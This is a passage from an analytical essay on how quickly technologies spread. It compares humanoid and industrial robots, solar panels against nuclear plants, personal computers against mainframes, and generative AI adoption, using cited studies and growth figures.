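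Robot assembly can speed up much faster than that. Figure says it went from making one humanoid a day to one an hour in under 120 days. Even running at that pace day and night, it would make only about 8,800 a year, far below the reducer limit. Cheaper robot hands don't remove the bottleneck either. *China's price war cuts humanoid robot hand costs in half* (Liao, 2026) reports that high-precision parts have resisted the price cuts. *Humanoid robots near mass production as suppliers face precision, ramp-up test* (Lin, 2026) also describes precision and the pace of expansion as the main tests for suppliers.

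Solar panels, the usual example of a small unit that spreads quickly, are made in very large factories, and part of the fall in their cost came from building bigger factories. Large factories can therefore help a small product spread, as long as companies build them early enough.

Robots, like solar panels, keep working after they leave the factory, so the number in use can grow even if factory output stays the same. An AI agent needs a data centre every hour it works, so doubling the number of agents takes twice the computing power unless each agent needs less of it. Agents do become more efficient. If efficiency triples every year, as Todd assumes, the same chips could serve nine times as many equally capable agents after two years. However, users may instead choose more capable agents that need more computing power.

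### Where the three positions part

| Question | Small units spread faster | Installation sets the pace | Large projects set the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the relevant unit? | One robot or subscription | One working installation | The product and the plants behind it |
| What happens if a robot's price halves? | Most buyers order more | Mainly large sites order more | Sales grow only if makers have spare capacity |
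| Which costs are hardest to cut? | None in particular, since costs fall with output | Site work and reorganisation | Precision parts, chips and power |
| Can small firms adopt as quickly as large ones? | Yes, because they can start with one | No, because site work costs them more per robot | Only if suppliers have enough to go round |
| What would much better AI change? | It would make robots useful to more buyers | It could remove much of the site work | It would help little until it sped up construction |

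Prices and waiting times can help distinguish the last position from the other two. Buyers queue and sellers can charge more when supply is the limit, whereas sellers have to cut prices when demand is. Humanoid makers are cutting prices, and their 2025 output was only about a thirtieth of the reducer limit, so large projects do not yet seem to be holding humanoids back. AI agents fit the supply explanation better, given the usage limits and high chip rents, although falling rents would weaken it.

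It is harder to predict whether AI will shorten construction itself. Todd and Forethought expect it to, while Denain and Rivière leave the possibility out of their estimates. Evidence would come from the time between ground-breaking and full output at new reducer factories, chip plants and power stations. If those times fell sharply, producing a billion robots a year would become much easier.

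## Solar panels compared with nuclear plants

The energy charts behind the small-unit claim mix products that do different jobs, such as cars and power stations, so some of the differences in speed may come from the job rather than the unit size. Solar panels and nuclear reactors are easier to compare because both produce electricity, but a panel costs around $100 and a reactor costs billions. The comparison is still imperfect because a reactor runs day and night, while a panel works only in daylight.

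Solar panels reached more countries sooner than nuclear plants did. But in the countries that built reactors, nuclear output grew about three times as fast at its peak as solar output later did. Solar has closed much of that gap since 2023.

### Solar's slow start

Solar panels and nuclear plants both date from 1954, when Bell Labs demonstrated the first practical silicon solar cell and the Soviet Union connected the first nuclear power station to a grid. Thirty years later, nuclear power was growing at its fastest pace ever, while solar cells were still so expensive that people used them mainly in spacecraft, remote places and pocket calculators. DW's *Solar is winning the energy race* (2026) lists these early uses.

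Solar supplied 1.1% of the world's electricity in 2015 and 8.7% in 2025, according to *Global Electricity Review 2026*, a report by the think tank Ember (Fulghum, Suarez and colleagues, 2026). Output grew by an average of 27% a year over that decade, doubling roughly every three years. If those two shares lie on a logistic curve that ends at 100% of world electricity, solar needs about 21 years to go from 1% to 50%. If the curve ends at half the world's electricity, going from 1% to 50% of that ceiling takes almost as long. That is quicker than the median record in Greene and colleagues' data, which took 29 years, but less than half as fast as home computers. The 21 years don't include the 60 years before solar reached 1%.

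Cheaper panels, partly the result of bigger factories, made the growth possible. Fulghum and colleagues report that panel prices fell 90% between 2015 and 2024. Solar output grew about eightfold over those years, or three doublings, so a learning rate of 20% per doubling would have cut the price only by half. Woodwell Climate's *Crucial industries could be uncompetitive without renewable power* (2026) reports that solar prices fell more slowly, by 14% a year or 78% over a decade, which is still more than that learning rate would produce. Panel makers' prices probably fell further than their costs, as Unitree's did.

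### Forecasts that were too low

Forecasters have missed most of this growth. The International Energy Agency (IEA) has repeatedly underestimated solar for 15 years, and *Beyond 2050* (2025), a study of future solar and wind capacity, finds the same bias in the agency's earlier scenarios. In one case, growth that the agency expected to take 20 years took six, according to The Conversation's *When it comes to power, solar is about to leave nuclear*. The environmental group Greenpeace came closest, but its forecasts were also far too low.

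Woodwell Climate attributes the forecasting errors to the assumption that renewable prices will improve only slightly. That assumption leaves out how falling costs increase sales, which lower costs further. People who forecast robot adoption by extrapolating steep trends can fairly cite solar's record, but like RethinkX's tenfold rule, it leaves out products that did worse than expected.

The IEA's newest forecast is also cautious. The agency expects 3.6 terawatts (3,600 gigawatts) of new solar capacity between 2026 and 2031 (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*). Over six years that is 600 gigawatts a year, about the same as the 605 gigawatts it counted in 2025, which implies that yearly additions have stopped growing. The world has about 3 terawatts of panels today, so at that pace the total would take five years to double instead of three.

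This time the caution may be justified. The industry group SolarPower Europe expects additions to fall 8%, from 664 gigawatts in 2025 to 612 in 2026, according to pv Europe's *Global solar installations hit record 664 GW 2025*. That would be the first drop in more than two decades. The research firm GlobalData also expects a fall in 2026 but calls it the first since 2018, according to Power Technology's *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time* (2026). SolarPower Europe has also cut its forecast of total capacity in 2030 from 7.1 to 6.6 terawatts.

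### Why countries built reactors

Nuclear power grew fastest in the early 1980s. Its share of world electricity reached 17.5% in 1996 and fell to 9% by 2024, according to pv magazine's *2024 record nuclear power output irrelevant to global energy landscape* (2025). In the 20 years to mid-2025, the world started up 104 reactors and closed 101. China started 51 of these and closed none, so the rest of the world closed almost twice as many as it opened.

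Solar has caught up with nuclear in total output, though estimates differ on whether it was ahead in 2025. Fulghum and colleagues count 2,778 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billions of kilowatt-hours) of solar electricity that year and 2,812 of nuclear. The World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* (2026) puts nuclear output at 2,702 TWh, which would put solar ahead.

Brutschin, Cherp and Jewell (2021), in *Failing the formative phase*, studied whether and when 79 countries connected their first sizeable commercial reactor between 1950 and 2018. Countries were more likely to do so if they had a large economy, fast-growing electricity demand and dependence on imported energy, or were close to a country that supplied reactors. By the 1990s, few countries without reactors had both fast-growing demand and the means to build one. Nuclear accidents explained little of nuclear power's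 failure to spread to new countries.

Three quarters of the countries whose nuclear growth has peaked had reached that peak by 1985, the year before the Chernobyl disaster. The timing therefore doesn't fit well with Chernobyl as the cause of the slowdown, though the disaster may have kept growth from recovering. The usual explanation gives accidents a bigger part. Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source*, for example, attributes the end of nuclear's growth to Chernobyl.

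Germany and Japan show how much national circumstances matter. *Comparing electricity transitions* (Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues, 2017) describes how their energy systems developed along very similar lines in the 1970s and 1980s. From the 1990s, Germany became a leader in renewables and turned away from nuclear power, while Japan built more reactors. Both could buy the same technologies, so unit size cannot explain the difference. The study's explanations include Japan's faster-growing demand and greater worry about energy supplies.

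### Reaching countries and growing within them

Vinichenko, Jewell and Jacobsson (2023), in *Historical diffusion of nuclear, wind and solar power in different national contexts*, measured the two kinds of speed separately. They studied the 67 countries that use more than 30 TWh of electricity a year, which produce over 95% of the world's supply. They count nuclear power as having taken off once a country has one commercial-size reactor, or two if the first was small or the second came much later. They count wind and solar as having taken off once they pass 1% of the country's electricity.

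To measure the second kind of speed, they fitted two S-shaped curves to each country's output, the logistic curve and the similar Gompertz curve, which bends earlier and flattens more gradually. They took the yearly growth at the steepest point, or the average over the latest three years where growth was still accelerating, and divided it by the country's total electricity supply. A rate of 1% means the technology added output worth 1% of the country's electricity each year.

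| | Nuclear | Wind | Solar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries where it took off (of 67) | 30 | 39 | 42 |
| Years to go from 2 countries to 20 | 23 | 15 | 10 |
| Median peak growth, % of supply a year | 2.6 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Middle half of countries | 1.3 to 6 | 0.6 to 1.7 | 0.5 to 1.3 |
| Fastest country | France, 9.8 | Portugal, 2.9 | Australia, 2.3 |
| Whole world | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The small unit does better in the first two rows and the large one does better in the others. Wind, whose units are intermediate in size, falls between solar and nuclear in every row.

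Solar ranks ahead of nuclear if one counts capacity instead of electricity. For every TWh of national supply, the median country at its peak added 8.2 megawatts of solar capacity a year, compared with 3.3 of nuclear. Capacity is what a plant can produce at full power, and over a year solar plants average 11% of that, while reactors average 79%. Solar therefore added less than a third as much electricity as nuclear, despite adding more than twice the capacity. Electricity is the better measure here because it is what customers buy.

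Amory Lovins and colleagues had earlier found that renewables grew faster than nuclear power. Vinichenko and colleagues attribute the disagreement to Lovins and colleagues comparing absolute amounts of electricity rather than shares of the total. The world's electricity system was two and a half times smaller in the mid-1980s than it is now, so the same number of terawatt-hours was a bigger share. Absolute growth is the right measure of how fast factories can expand, but most questions about robots and work are about how fast a technology replaces an older one, for which share is the right measure.

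The median for nuclear power has its own bias. It covers only the 20 countries with enough nuclear growth to measure, and leaves out countries that never built a reactor instead of counting them as zeros. Many of the 20 were industrial democracies reacting to the oil crises of the 1970s. The worldwide figure avoids this problem, and by that measure nuclear's peak was still almost three times solar's.

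### What has changed since 2023

The study measured solar growth while it was still accelerating worldwide and in eight of the 24 countries with measurable growth. Solar output has since doubled. The table shows the solar electricity that each place added in 2025, from Fulghum and colleagues, as a share of its total electricity demand. The demand totals for the EU and Pakistan are estimates from other figures in the same report.

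| | Solar added in 2025 (TWh) | Electricity demand (TWh) | Added as % of demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 636 | 31,779 | 2.0 |
| China | 336 | 10,573 | 3.2 |
| India | 53 | 2,083 | 2.5 |
| EU | 60 | about 2,780 | 2.2 |
| United States | 85 | 4,536 | 1.9 |
| Pakistan | 17 | about 200 | about 9 |

Vinichenko and colleagues found no electricity system above 1,000 TWh where wind or solar grew faster than 1.1% a year. All four large systems in the table have now well exceeded that rate. The EU added solar faster than the 1.6% a year in its 2022 REPowerEU plan, a rate the study described as unprecedented for a system of that size. Pakistan came close to France's record, but only for one year, and much of the growth was in small private systems.

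A single year is a less strict test than the study's three-year average. Averaged over 2023 to 2025, solar added about 1.5% of world electricity a year, just above nuclear's global peak of 1.4%. China's three-year average is roughly 2.5%, still below the 3% that nuclear reached in Western Europe. Solar has therefore grown slightly faster than nuclear did worldwide, but nuclear still leads in the best national and regional cases. It is unclear whether solar has caught up in the typical country, because nobody has yet repeated the calculation for all 67 countries.

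At the average running rate in 2025, a one-gigawatt reactor produces about 7.3 TWh a year. Matching one year of solar growth would have taken 87 new reactors of that size, compared with the 104 reactors the world started up in two decades.

### Why both results hold

Large units can be slow to start and still grow quickly, because each one adds so much output. Based on the study's averages, a one-gigawatt reactor produces about 6.9 TWh a year. That is 23% of all electricity in the smallest country in the sample, which uses 30 TWh. In a country that uses 100 TWh it is 7%, a larger share than any solar programme in the study reached in two years. Generating as much from solar takes over 7 gigawatts of capacity, or about 16 million panels of 450 watts each.

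Many countries never started building nuclear plants for the same reason. A country that gets 23% of its power from one reactor needs the money to build it and backup power for when it stops. Vinichenko and colleagues found that larger economies were more likely to adopt nuclear power. The effect of economic size was weaker for solar and absent for wind.

Large units also make growth uneven. Growth can stop once a government has finished its planned reactors, as it did in 15 of the 20 nuclear countries. Solar growth had stalled in only six of 24 countries.

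Counting the countries that use a power source corresponds to counting the firms that own at least one robot, and the growth rate corresponds to the share of work robots take over each year. The solar record gives good reason to expect small machines to reach more firms than large automation projects do. It gives less reason to expect them to take over work faster, because solar took about 70 years to overtake the best growth rate that nuclear power had reached in 30.

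### Governments, grids and permits

Falling costs did not drive nuclear's rapid growth. Vinichenko and colleagues cite Arnulf Grubler's study of the French programme, the fastest of all, which found that reactors became more expensive as France built more of them. They suggest that governments find a few large projects easier to plan and manage than many small ones. State backing was also important early on for small units. Countries that had adopted wind by 2009 or solar by 2015 had more capable governments than those that hadn't, although this difference has since disappeared.

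Despite having millions of buyers, solar still depends heavily on policy, above all in China, which installed 58% of the world's new capacity in 2025. China replaced fixed tariffs with competitive auctions in mid-2025. Developers rushed to finish projects before the change and slowed down afterwards, according to PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA*. SolarPower Europe expects Chinese installations to fall 24% in 2026, which would outweigh growth everywhere else, including 48% in the Middle East and Africa (pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026)).

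The IEA cut its solar forecast for the United States by almost 40% because of limits on permits for federal land and the early end of tax credits, according to its *Renewable electricity*. Low prices still have some effect there. Scientific American reports that solar supplied more American electricity than coal in May 2026, a first for any month.

Grids also limit how fast solar can spread. Solar was likely to pass 20% of electricity demand in more than ten countries in 2026, according to de l'Epine (2026), of the IEA's photovoltaic research programme. At such shares, grid operators increasingly have to switch panels off at midday because the network cannot use or move all the power. SolarPower Europe gives grid congestion as a reason for its lower 2030 forecast.

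Adding more panels makes this problem worse, because nearby panels all produce at the same hours and each new one lowers the price that the others earn. Gombar calls this revenue cannibalisation in *Solar Set to Rule World's Power Supply*. Batteries help by moving the power to the evening, and their price fell 45% in 2025, but the batteries added that year could shift only 14% of the new solar output. Without storage and cables, the thousandth panel in a region is worth less than the first, even though the two are identical. The cost of the surrounding system therefore rises with the number of panels instead of being spread over them.

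### How far the comparison carries over to robots

A solar panel needs no skill to use. It has no moving parts, it does one thing, and its owner does not have to redesign any work around it. Its electricity is also easy to sell, because it runs the same appliances as electricity from a coal plant, and the grid can take it as long as the wires have spare capacity.

There is no such market for an hour of robot work. A warehouse operator has to find out whether a particular robot can move the boxes, how often it drops one and who will repair it. A cheap panel with low efficiency still produces power that can be sold, but a humanoid that fails at the task isn't worth buying even at a tenth of the price. The solar record is therefore a better guide for robots that already do a standard job reliably, such as cleaning floors, than for general-purpose machines whose reliability is still unproven.

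Solar buyers also don't always try one panel and then add more. The IEA expects 2 of the next 3.6 terawatts of solar capacity to come from utility-scale plants, whose developers order panels in bulk. Buying robots in bulk would be as safe as buying panels in bulk only if each robot were useful by itself.

Solar's growth rate is also a poor match for the robot forecasts that cite solar prices. Makers had built about 21,000 humanoids by the end of 2025. If that total grew 27% a year, as solar output did over the last decade, it would take about 26 years to reach 10 million, or 1% of a market of a billion machines. Solar grew faster than that when it was smaller, so humanoids following solar's path would reach 10 million somewhat sooner. If the total kept doubling every six months, as it has recently, it would reach 10 million in four and a half years.

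## Personal computers in homes and in firms

A personal computer (PC), like a solar panel, is a small, cheap unit that buyers can add one at a time, but its value depends on what its owner learns to do with it. PCs reached offices within a few years of going on sale, but firms took much longer to gain much from computers, and the gains depended on how far they reorganised their work.

### Computers at home

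Companies began selling ready-made home computers in 1977. In 1984, the first year of the official count, 8.2% of American households had one, according to the Census Bureau's *Computer & Internet Trends in America*. The table's figures for 1998 and 2000 come from InternetNews' *Computer, Net Access Standard for Many Americans*, and those for 2015 and 2016 come from the Census Bureau's *Computer and Internet Use in the United States*.

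| Date | US households with a computer |
|---|---|
| 1984 | 8.2% |
| December 1998 | 42% |
| August 2000 | 51% |
| 2012 | 78.9% |
| 2015 | 79% |
| 2016, counting smartphones | 89% |

The share of homes with a computer had levelled off at about 79% before the count included smartphones. It had reached half of that, about 40%, by 1998, 21 years after the first sales. Going from 1% to 50% of the eventual market must have taken somewhat less than 21 years, but still about twice the nine years estimated for home computers across 31 countries. Countries that started later may have moved faster because they could buy better and cheaper machines.

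Computer prices, adjusted for quality, fell much faster than household ownership grew. *Beyond Computation* (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2000) puts the fall at about 25% a year. At that rate, the price of a given amount of computing power would have fallen by about 98% from 1984 to 1998, while the share of households with a computer doubled about every six years. But buyers used much of the gain to get better machines, so the price of a complete PC fell far less.

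Many early owners also had little use for the machine. In 1984, 59% of the adults who used a computer at home told the Census Bureau they were still learning to use it. They mostly used it for a few things, such as word processing, video games and work they had brought home.

The internet gave households another reason to buy a computer. In 1997, fewer than half of the households with a computer had someone who went online, but by August 2000 about four fifths did. Computer ownership rose by about 2.4 percentage points a year from 1984 to 1998, and by more than five points a year over the next 20 months. Some of that acceleration would have happened without the internet, because an S-curve is steepest near its middle.

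### Mainframes, minicomputers and PCs at work

For decades before the PC, large organisations used mainframes, big central machines that many employees shared through terminals. Paul David's *Understanding the Digital Economy's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* describes them as standing in specially built, air-conditioned centres with their own technical staff. Each was a large, indivisible purchase, but they already paid off for big companies in the 1950s and 1960s. Smaller, cheaper minicomputers later brought computing to smaller organisations.

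In 1984, three years after IBM launched its PC, 25% of American workers used a computer in their jobs. This survey figure covers any computer, including mainframe terminals, so it overstates how far PCs had spread.

Small computers mostly went to new users instead of replacing large ones. Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996), in *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers*, tracked mainframes' share of the value of American computers, excluding PCs. That share fell sharply across the whole market from 1970 to the mid-1980s as smaller machines spread, but mainframes stayed dominant in the computing centres of large organisations throughout the 1980s.

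A thousand separate PCs could not run a bank's accounts, so they failed Wilson and colleagues' most basic condition, that small units can do the large unit's job. Around 1989, networks changed this by letting a group of cheap computers compete with a mainframe. In a client/server system, PCs on people's desks (the clients) handle typing and display, while somewhat larger machines (the servers) store data and process transactions.

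### Who gave up their mainframes

Bresnahan and Greenstein used this switch to study co-invention by users. Their data came from a market research firm's yearly surveys of computing centres. They followed 12,545 centres that had a mainframe in 1989, more than half of all large computing sites in the United States, until the end of 1994.

| Reached by the end of 1994 | Centres | Share |
|---|---|---|
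| Bought some server-class machines | 7,515 | 60% |
| Had a substantial amount of server capacity | 5,409 | 43% |
| Removed the last mainframe | 1,857 | 15% |

These shares are minimums, because about a fifth of the centres left the survey before it ended. The first row also counts workstations that engineers may have used on their own. If only machines running typical server software count, that share falls to 42%. On either count, far more centres had bought small machines than had given up their mainframes. Total mainframe capacity kept growing, though more slowly, because many centres put new applications on servers and left the old ones on the mainframe.

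A popular theory at the time predicted that organisations with the most complicated computing would switch first, because their staff were the unhappiest with the mainframe and they had the most to gain from easy-to-use PCs. Bresnahan and Greenstein tested this and several other theories using the software that each centre named as its most important in 1989. They estimated how long centres with different kinds of software took to start and finish the switch.

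The organisations with the most complicated computing moved last. The early group, about 20% of centres, came mostly from industries that employ many engineers, such as oil and gas, chemicals and electrical equipment. Engineers needed fast calculations, and few other people's jobs depended on how their programs worked. The late group, about 45%, included banks, insurers, some retailers, and state and local governments.

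A bank's computer is tied to its cash machines, tellers, call centre and nightly accounts. To move these to a new system, the bank has to rewrite software, redefine jobs and sometimes change how it deals with customers and suppliers, without interrupting its service. Some organisations ran the old and new systems side by side for many months, which could mean paying twice for equipment and software that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a year.

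Hardware had historically made up only a fifth to a quarter of a computing centre's budget, so halving its price would have saved 10% to 13% of that budget.

Bresnahan and Greenstein found less support for two other explanations. The first is that IBM and other mainframe makers locked in their customers. Centres that relied heavily on their mainframe maker's software did start later, but they did not clearly finish later. The second is that computing departments protected their own jobs. Centres with a lot of complex software written in-house also started later, but they did not finish later. Both patterns fit better with users needing time to rebuild their systems.

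The differences are clear but not huge. A centre with a lot of scientific software started about 13% sooner than one with mostly basic system software, and the gap between the simplest and most complex centres was over 25%. Bresnahan and Greenstein inferred the cost of reorganising from the type of software instead of measuring it. They could not follow new organisations that bought small machines from the start and so would have had no old system to replace.

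### What firms spent around each computer

The cost of reorganising is easier to see in individual projects. Brynjolfsson and Hitt cite a survey of companies that installed enterprise resource planning systems, which run accounts, orders and stock together. The typical project had a start-up cost of $20.5 million. Computer hardware made up less than 4% of that, and software licences and development another 16%. Most of the remaining $16 million or so went on consultants, redesigning business processes and training. Halving the price of the computers would have cut the total by less than 2%. The total excludes the time of the company's own managers and staff.

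Brynjolfsson and co-authors used stock prices to estimate hidden assets across the economy. If investors value a company well above its buildings, machines and other recorded assets, it probably owns something the accounts miss, such as trained staff or better procedures. An early estimate for large American firms from 1987 to 1994 found that a dollar of ordinary capital was associated with about a dollar of market value, and a dollar of computer capital with $5 to $20. That suggests $4 to $19 of hidden assets for every dollar of computers. A later analysis of 800 large firms found a ratio of about ten to one.

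In *Intangible Assets*, Hitt, Yang and Brynjolfsson (2002) estimated about $12 of market value per dollar of computer hardware and software, with a standard error of $4, according to slides by the economist Chad Syverson (2022). The 95% confidence interval is roughly $4 to $20, which is wide but excludes the possibility that computers were worth only what they cost.

These ratios do not show that each computer caused ten dollars of spending on reorganisation, because well-run firms may buy more computers and also be worth more for other reasons. One study that Brynjolfsson and Hitt cited found that factories with advanced equipment were often more productive even before they installed it. When Brynjolfsson and Hitt controlled for fixed differences between firms, the estimated effect of computers fell by about half. They interpret those differences as slowly changing ways of organising work,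 but the differences could also reflect good management in general.

How firms made decisions mattered too. Firms in the top half for both computer investment and decentralised decision-making were about 5% more productive than firms in the top half for only one.

A case study in *Beyond Computation* shows how old work habits can limit the gains from new machines. A medical products manufacturer, which the researchers call MacroMed, bought flexible, computer-controlled machines to make a greater variety of products. It also stopped paying workers by the piece and let them schedule the machines. But the workers kept to the old rule of avoiding changeovers between products, and ran the new machines much like the old ones. The company then moved the equipment to a new site with young workers who did not know the old habits. Productivity rose so much that managers had the windows painted black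 to hide the system from competitors.

### The delay before productivity rose

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Studies of individual firms began to find gains soon afterwards. *Is Information Systems Spending Productive?* estimated that computers in 367 large firms earned a gross return of over 50% a year between 1987 and 1991. But computers lose value so quickly that a firm needs a return of about 42% a year to cover their cost.

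The return on computers also grew with time. *Computing Productivity* (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2003) compared changes in computer use with changes in productivity at 527 large American firms between 1987 and 1994. Computers earned about a normal return over one year, but their contribution was up to five times as large over five to seven years. Brynjolfsson and Hitt attribute the difference to the reorganisation that firms carry out over those years. The data cover all kinds of computers, not only PCs.

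The delay was longer in the national figures. Computers added about 0.3 percentage points a year to American output growth in the 1970s and 1980s, and 1.0 to 1.1 points in the late 1990s, more than 15 years after the IBM PC came out. Part of the gain came from the computer industry itself, which was making far better computers for the same price.

Some of the delay may be a measurement error. National statistics have mostly treated spending on new procedures and skills as a cost instead of an investment, so they understate output while firms are reorganising and overstate productivity growth afterwards. Economists call this the productivity J-curve. Syverson calculates that correcting the error linked to computer hardware raises the 2016 level of American productivity by 3.7%. The error built up over almost 50 years, so it averages less than a tenth of a percentage point a year, although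 it could have been larger when firms were reorganising most.

Any firm could buy the same PCs, but some built far more assets around them than others. *IT, AI and the Growth of Intangible Capital* (Tambe, Hitt and colleagues, 2019) estimates that the assets firms built around computers made up about 25% of their total assets by 2016, and that a small group of "superstar" firms owned a disproportionate share.

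### Generative AI at the same age

Generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request, lets researchers repeat the test with an even cheaper unit. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) compares the early spread of generative AI with that of the PC and the internet. Bick, Blandin and Deming modelled their questions on those the Census Bureau had asked about computers since 1984, so that the answers would be comparable.

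Bick and colleagues surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64 online and collected over 10,000 responses in August and November 2024. The respondents came from a commercial panel rather than a random sample, so they weighted the answers to match the official labour survey on age, education, occupation and other traits. They also put the questions to a different online panel and got very similar results.

The estimates rose between the February 2025 version and the latest one, which appeared in the journal *Management Science*, although both describe late 2024.

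| Late 2024 | February 2025 version | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 18 to 64 who use generative AI | 39% | 45% |
| Workers who used it for work in the previous week | 23% | 27% |
| Workers who used it every workday | 9% | 10% |
| Share of all work hours that involve it | 1% to 5% | 1% to 7% |
| Time saved, as a share of all work hours | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Adoption at work compared with the PC | as fast | faster |

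Whether generative AI has spread faster than the PC at work therefore depends on fairly small revisions to the estimates. Its lead is much clearer when home use is included. Nearly 40% of adults had used generative AI after about two years, compared with 20% for the internet after two years and 20% for the PC after three, according to an interview with Deming in the Harvard Gazette (2024).

The comparison overstates how fast PCs spread. It counts from the release of the IBM PC in 1981, although companies had sold home computers since 1977, and its 1984 figure for workplaces can include people at mainframe terminals. But generative AI also had a big advantage. Most of its users already had a computer or smartphone and an internet connection, so earlier PC buyers had made much of the necessary investment.

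On days when workers used generative AI, about a third spent an hour or more on it and a fifth spent less than 15 minutes, according to the February 2025 version. The 1.4% of hours saved, averaged over all workers, is about 34 minutes in a 40-hour week. These are workers' own estimates, and an employer gains only if workers put the spare time to good use. The Census Bureau did not ask such questions in 1984, so nobody can compare how heavily people used personal computers and generative AI the same number of years after each was introduced.

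Later surveys show the same pattern. AI use reached 62% in May 2026, but only a quarter of users reported using it daily, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) examines which parts of their jobs workers use generative AI for. According to the St. Louis Fed's summary, at least a fifth of workers use it in more than 80% of occupations, but there are less than 3% of job tasks for which at least half of workers use it.

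Firms also appeared to lag behind their employees in adopting generative AI. In a Census Bureau survey, only 5.4% of businesses had adopted it in February 2024. Bick and colleagues think such surveys miss many employees who use it on their own initiative, as some did with earlier office software. A low price therefore seems to lead people to start using a $20 subscription sooner, as with the PC, but employers still have to decide what to change.

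### Whether plain language makes reorganising cheaper

Generative AI may not repeat the PC's long delay. Bick and colleagues suggest that it spread faster outside work than computers or the internet did because it costs little and needs no technical skill, whereas computers required expensive hardware and the internet required a modem and a contract. People who can ask for what they want also skip the learning stage that 59% of home computer users were still in during 1984. If much of the cost of co-invention came from people having to adapt to the machine, a machine that follows ordinary instructions should lower that cost.

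The organisations that struggled most with mainframes were the last to switch to client/server systems, although supporters of those systems had made a similar argument and expected easy-to-use PCs to win them over. A bank still had to decide who could change a customer's record and persuade its suppliers to alter their own systems, and a simpler screen helped with neither. An office can also repeat MacroMed's mistake by using AI to write the same reports faster when it no longer needs them.

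AI could still break the pattern by doing the reorganising itself. In the typical $20.5 million software project, free hardware and software would save only 20%. If AI agents also did half of the consulting, redesign and training, the saving would be about 60%. PCs never did that kind of work, so we can't tell from their history how much of it agents will take over.

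## Industrial robots since the 1960s

Robot arms have worked in factories since 1961, so there is a long record of how firms buy a small machine that needs a lot of other equipment. If buyers treat an arm as a module, a small firm should buy one and then add more. If they treat it as part of an installation, orders should come in batches, mostly from large plants that are building or refitting a production line. Buyers do both, as in Germany, where the median owner has two robots but the top 5% of owners hold more than half of the country's robots.

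General Motors put the first industrial robot, the Unimate, to work unloading a die-casting machine at a plant near Trenton, New Jersey. A magnetic drum stored 200 sets of positions, so engineers could change the robot's job by recording new ones. The drum also held commands that kept the arm in step with nearby equipment such as conveyors and parts feeders, according to Assembly Magazine. In 1970 GM built the first automatic spot-welding line, with 28 robots, at Lordstown, Ohio.

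### Eight countries from 1974 to 1985

Japan overtook the United States within a few years. Tani (1987), in *International Comparisons of Industrial Robot Penetration*, collected robot counts for eight countries. Japanese statistics also included manipulators steered by hand and machines that repeat one fixed sequence, so Tani removed both to make the figures comparable.

| Country | Robots in 1974 | Robots in 1984 | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, 1984 | Years behind Japan |
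|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1,000 | 67,300 | 56 | 0 |
| Sweden | 85 | 1,900 | 36 | not estimated |
| Belgium | no figure | 860 | 11 | not estimated |
| West Germany | 130 | 6,600 | 8.8 | 4.9 |
| United States | 1,200 | 14,550 | 7.5 | 4.3 |
| Italy | 90 | 2,585 | 6.2 | 5.8 |
| France | 30 | 2,750 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| United Kingdom | 50 | 2,623 | 4.8 | 7.5 |

Tani measured penetration by density, the number of robots per manufacturing worker. On a logarithmic scale the density curves of the six largest economies ran almost parallel, so Tani fitted them all with one equation:

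log(density) = A + b + 0.1675 × t

Here t is the number of years since 1980, A is a constant, and b is a shift for each country, which is zero for Japan and negative for the others. Since the logarithm is to base 10, density grew by a factor of 10^0.1675, or 1.47, each year, which doubles it every 22 months. Dividing the size of a country's b by 0.1675 gives its lag behind Japan in years. The equation fits the 51 observations with an R² of 0.96.

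Tani attributed the gaps to differences in the ratio of wages to robot prices. Because countries trade robots, Tani assumed that a given model cost about the same everywhere and compared density with wages alone. Among seven of the countries, wages explained 81% of the variation in density in 1984. Adding the United States cut that to 19%, because it had the highest wages but only about a seventh as many robots per worker as Japan. Tani attributed this to the strong dollar, which inflated American wages in the comparison, and calculated that the United States would fit the pattern at about 124 yen to the dollar, close to the 1987 rate.

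The exchange rate probably doesn't explain everything, because the United States was still an outlier three decades later. *Robots and International Economic Development*, by the American think tank ITIF, compared the number of robots in use in 2017 with the number predicted from wages. American adoption was 49% below the prediction, and South Korea ranked first. ITIF thinks government policy plays a key role, since several of the leading countries subsidise robots or help small manufacturers adopt them.

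### How the growth slowed

At a growth rate of 47% a year, Japan would have reached 446 robots per 10,000 workers by 1990. It reached that density only in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association. Germany has caught up with Japan, at 449, and the United States has reached 307.

If robot adoption had followed a logistic curve at Tani's growth rate, its diffusion time would have been about 12 years. The actual time depends on the ceiling, the density at which adoption levels off. South Korea has the highest density in the world, at 1,220. If that is also Japan's ceiling, Japan went from 5% of it in 1984 to 37% in 2024, which gives a diffusion time of over 70 years. With a ceiling of 600, the diffusion time would be about 55 years.

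A forecaster in 1985 could therefore have fitted a curve very closely to 11 years of data from six countries and still have been badly wrong within a decade. The six-month doubling time for humanoid robots is based on fewer years of data.

Worldwide growth slowed as well. The eight countries Tani studied had about 99,000 robots in 1984, more than 90% of all robots in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. By 2018 the world had 2.4 million, an average increase of about 10% a year. Denain and Rivière describe a long plateau during this period, which ended when Chinese manufacturing expanded in the 2010s.

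### Five million robots, mostly in a few places

Factories installed 254,000 robot arms in 2015 and 603,000 in 2025, according to the federation's latest count, reported in *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* (Popa, 2026). Installations grew 9% a year, doubling in about eight years, the same pace Denain and Rivière had estimated. Their figure of 570,000 for 2025, published before the count, was slightly low.

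| Year | Arms installed worldwide | Arms installed in China |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 553,000 | |
| 2023 | 541,000 | |
| 2024 | 542,000 | 295,000 |
| 2025 | 603,000 | 354,000 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 655,000 | |
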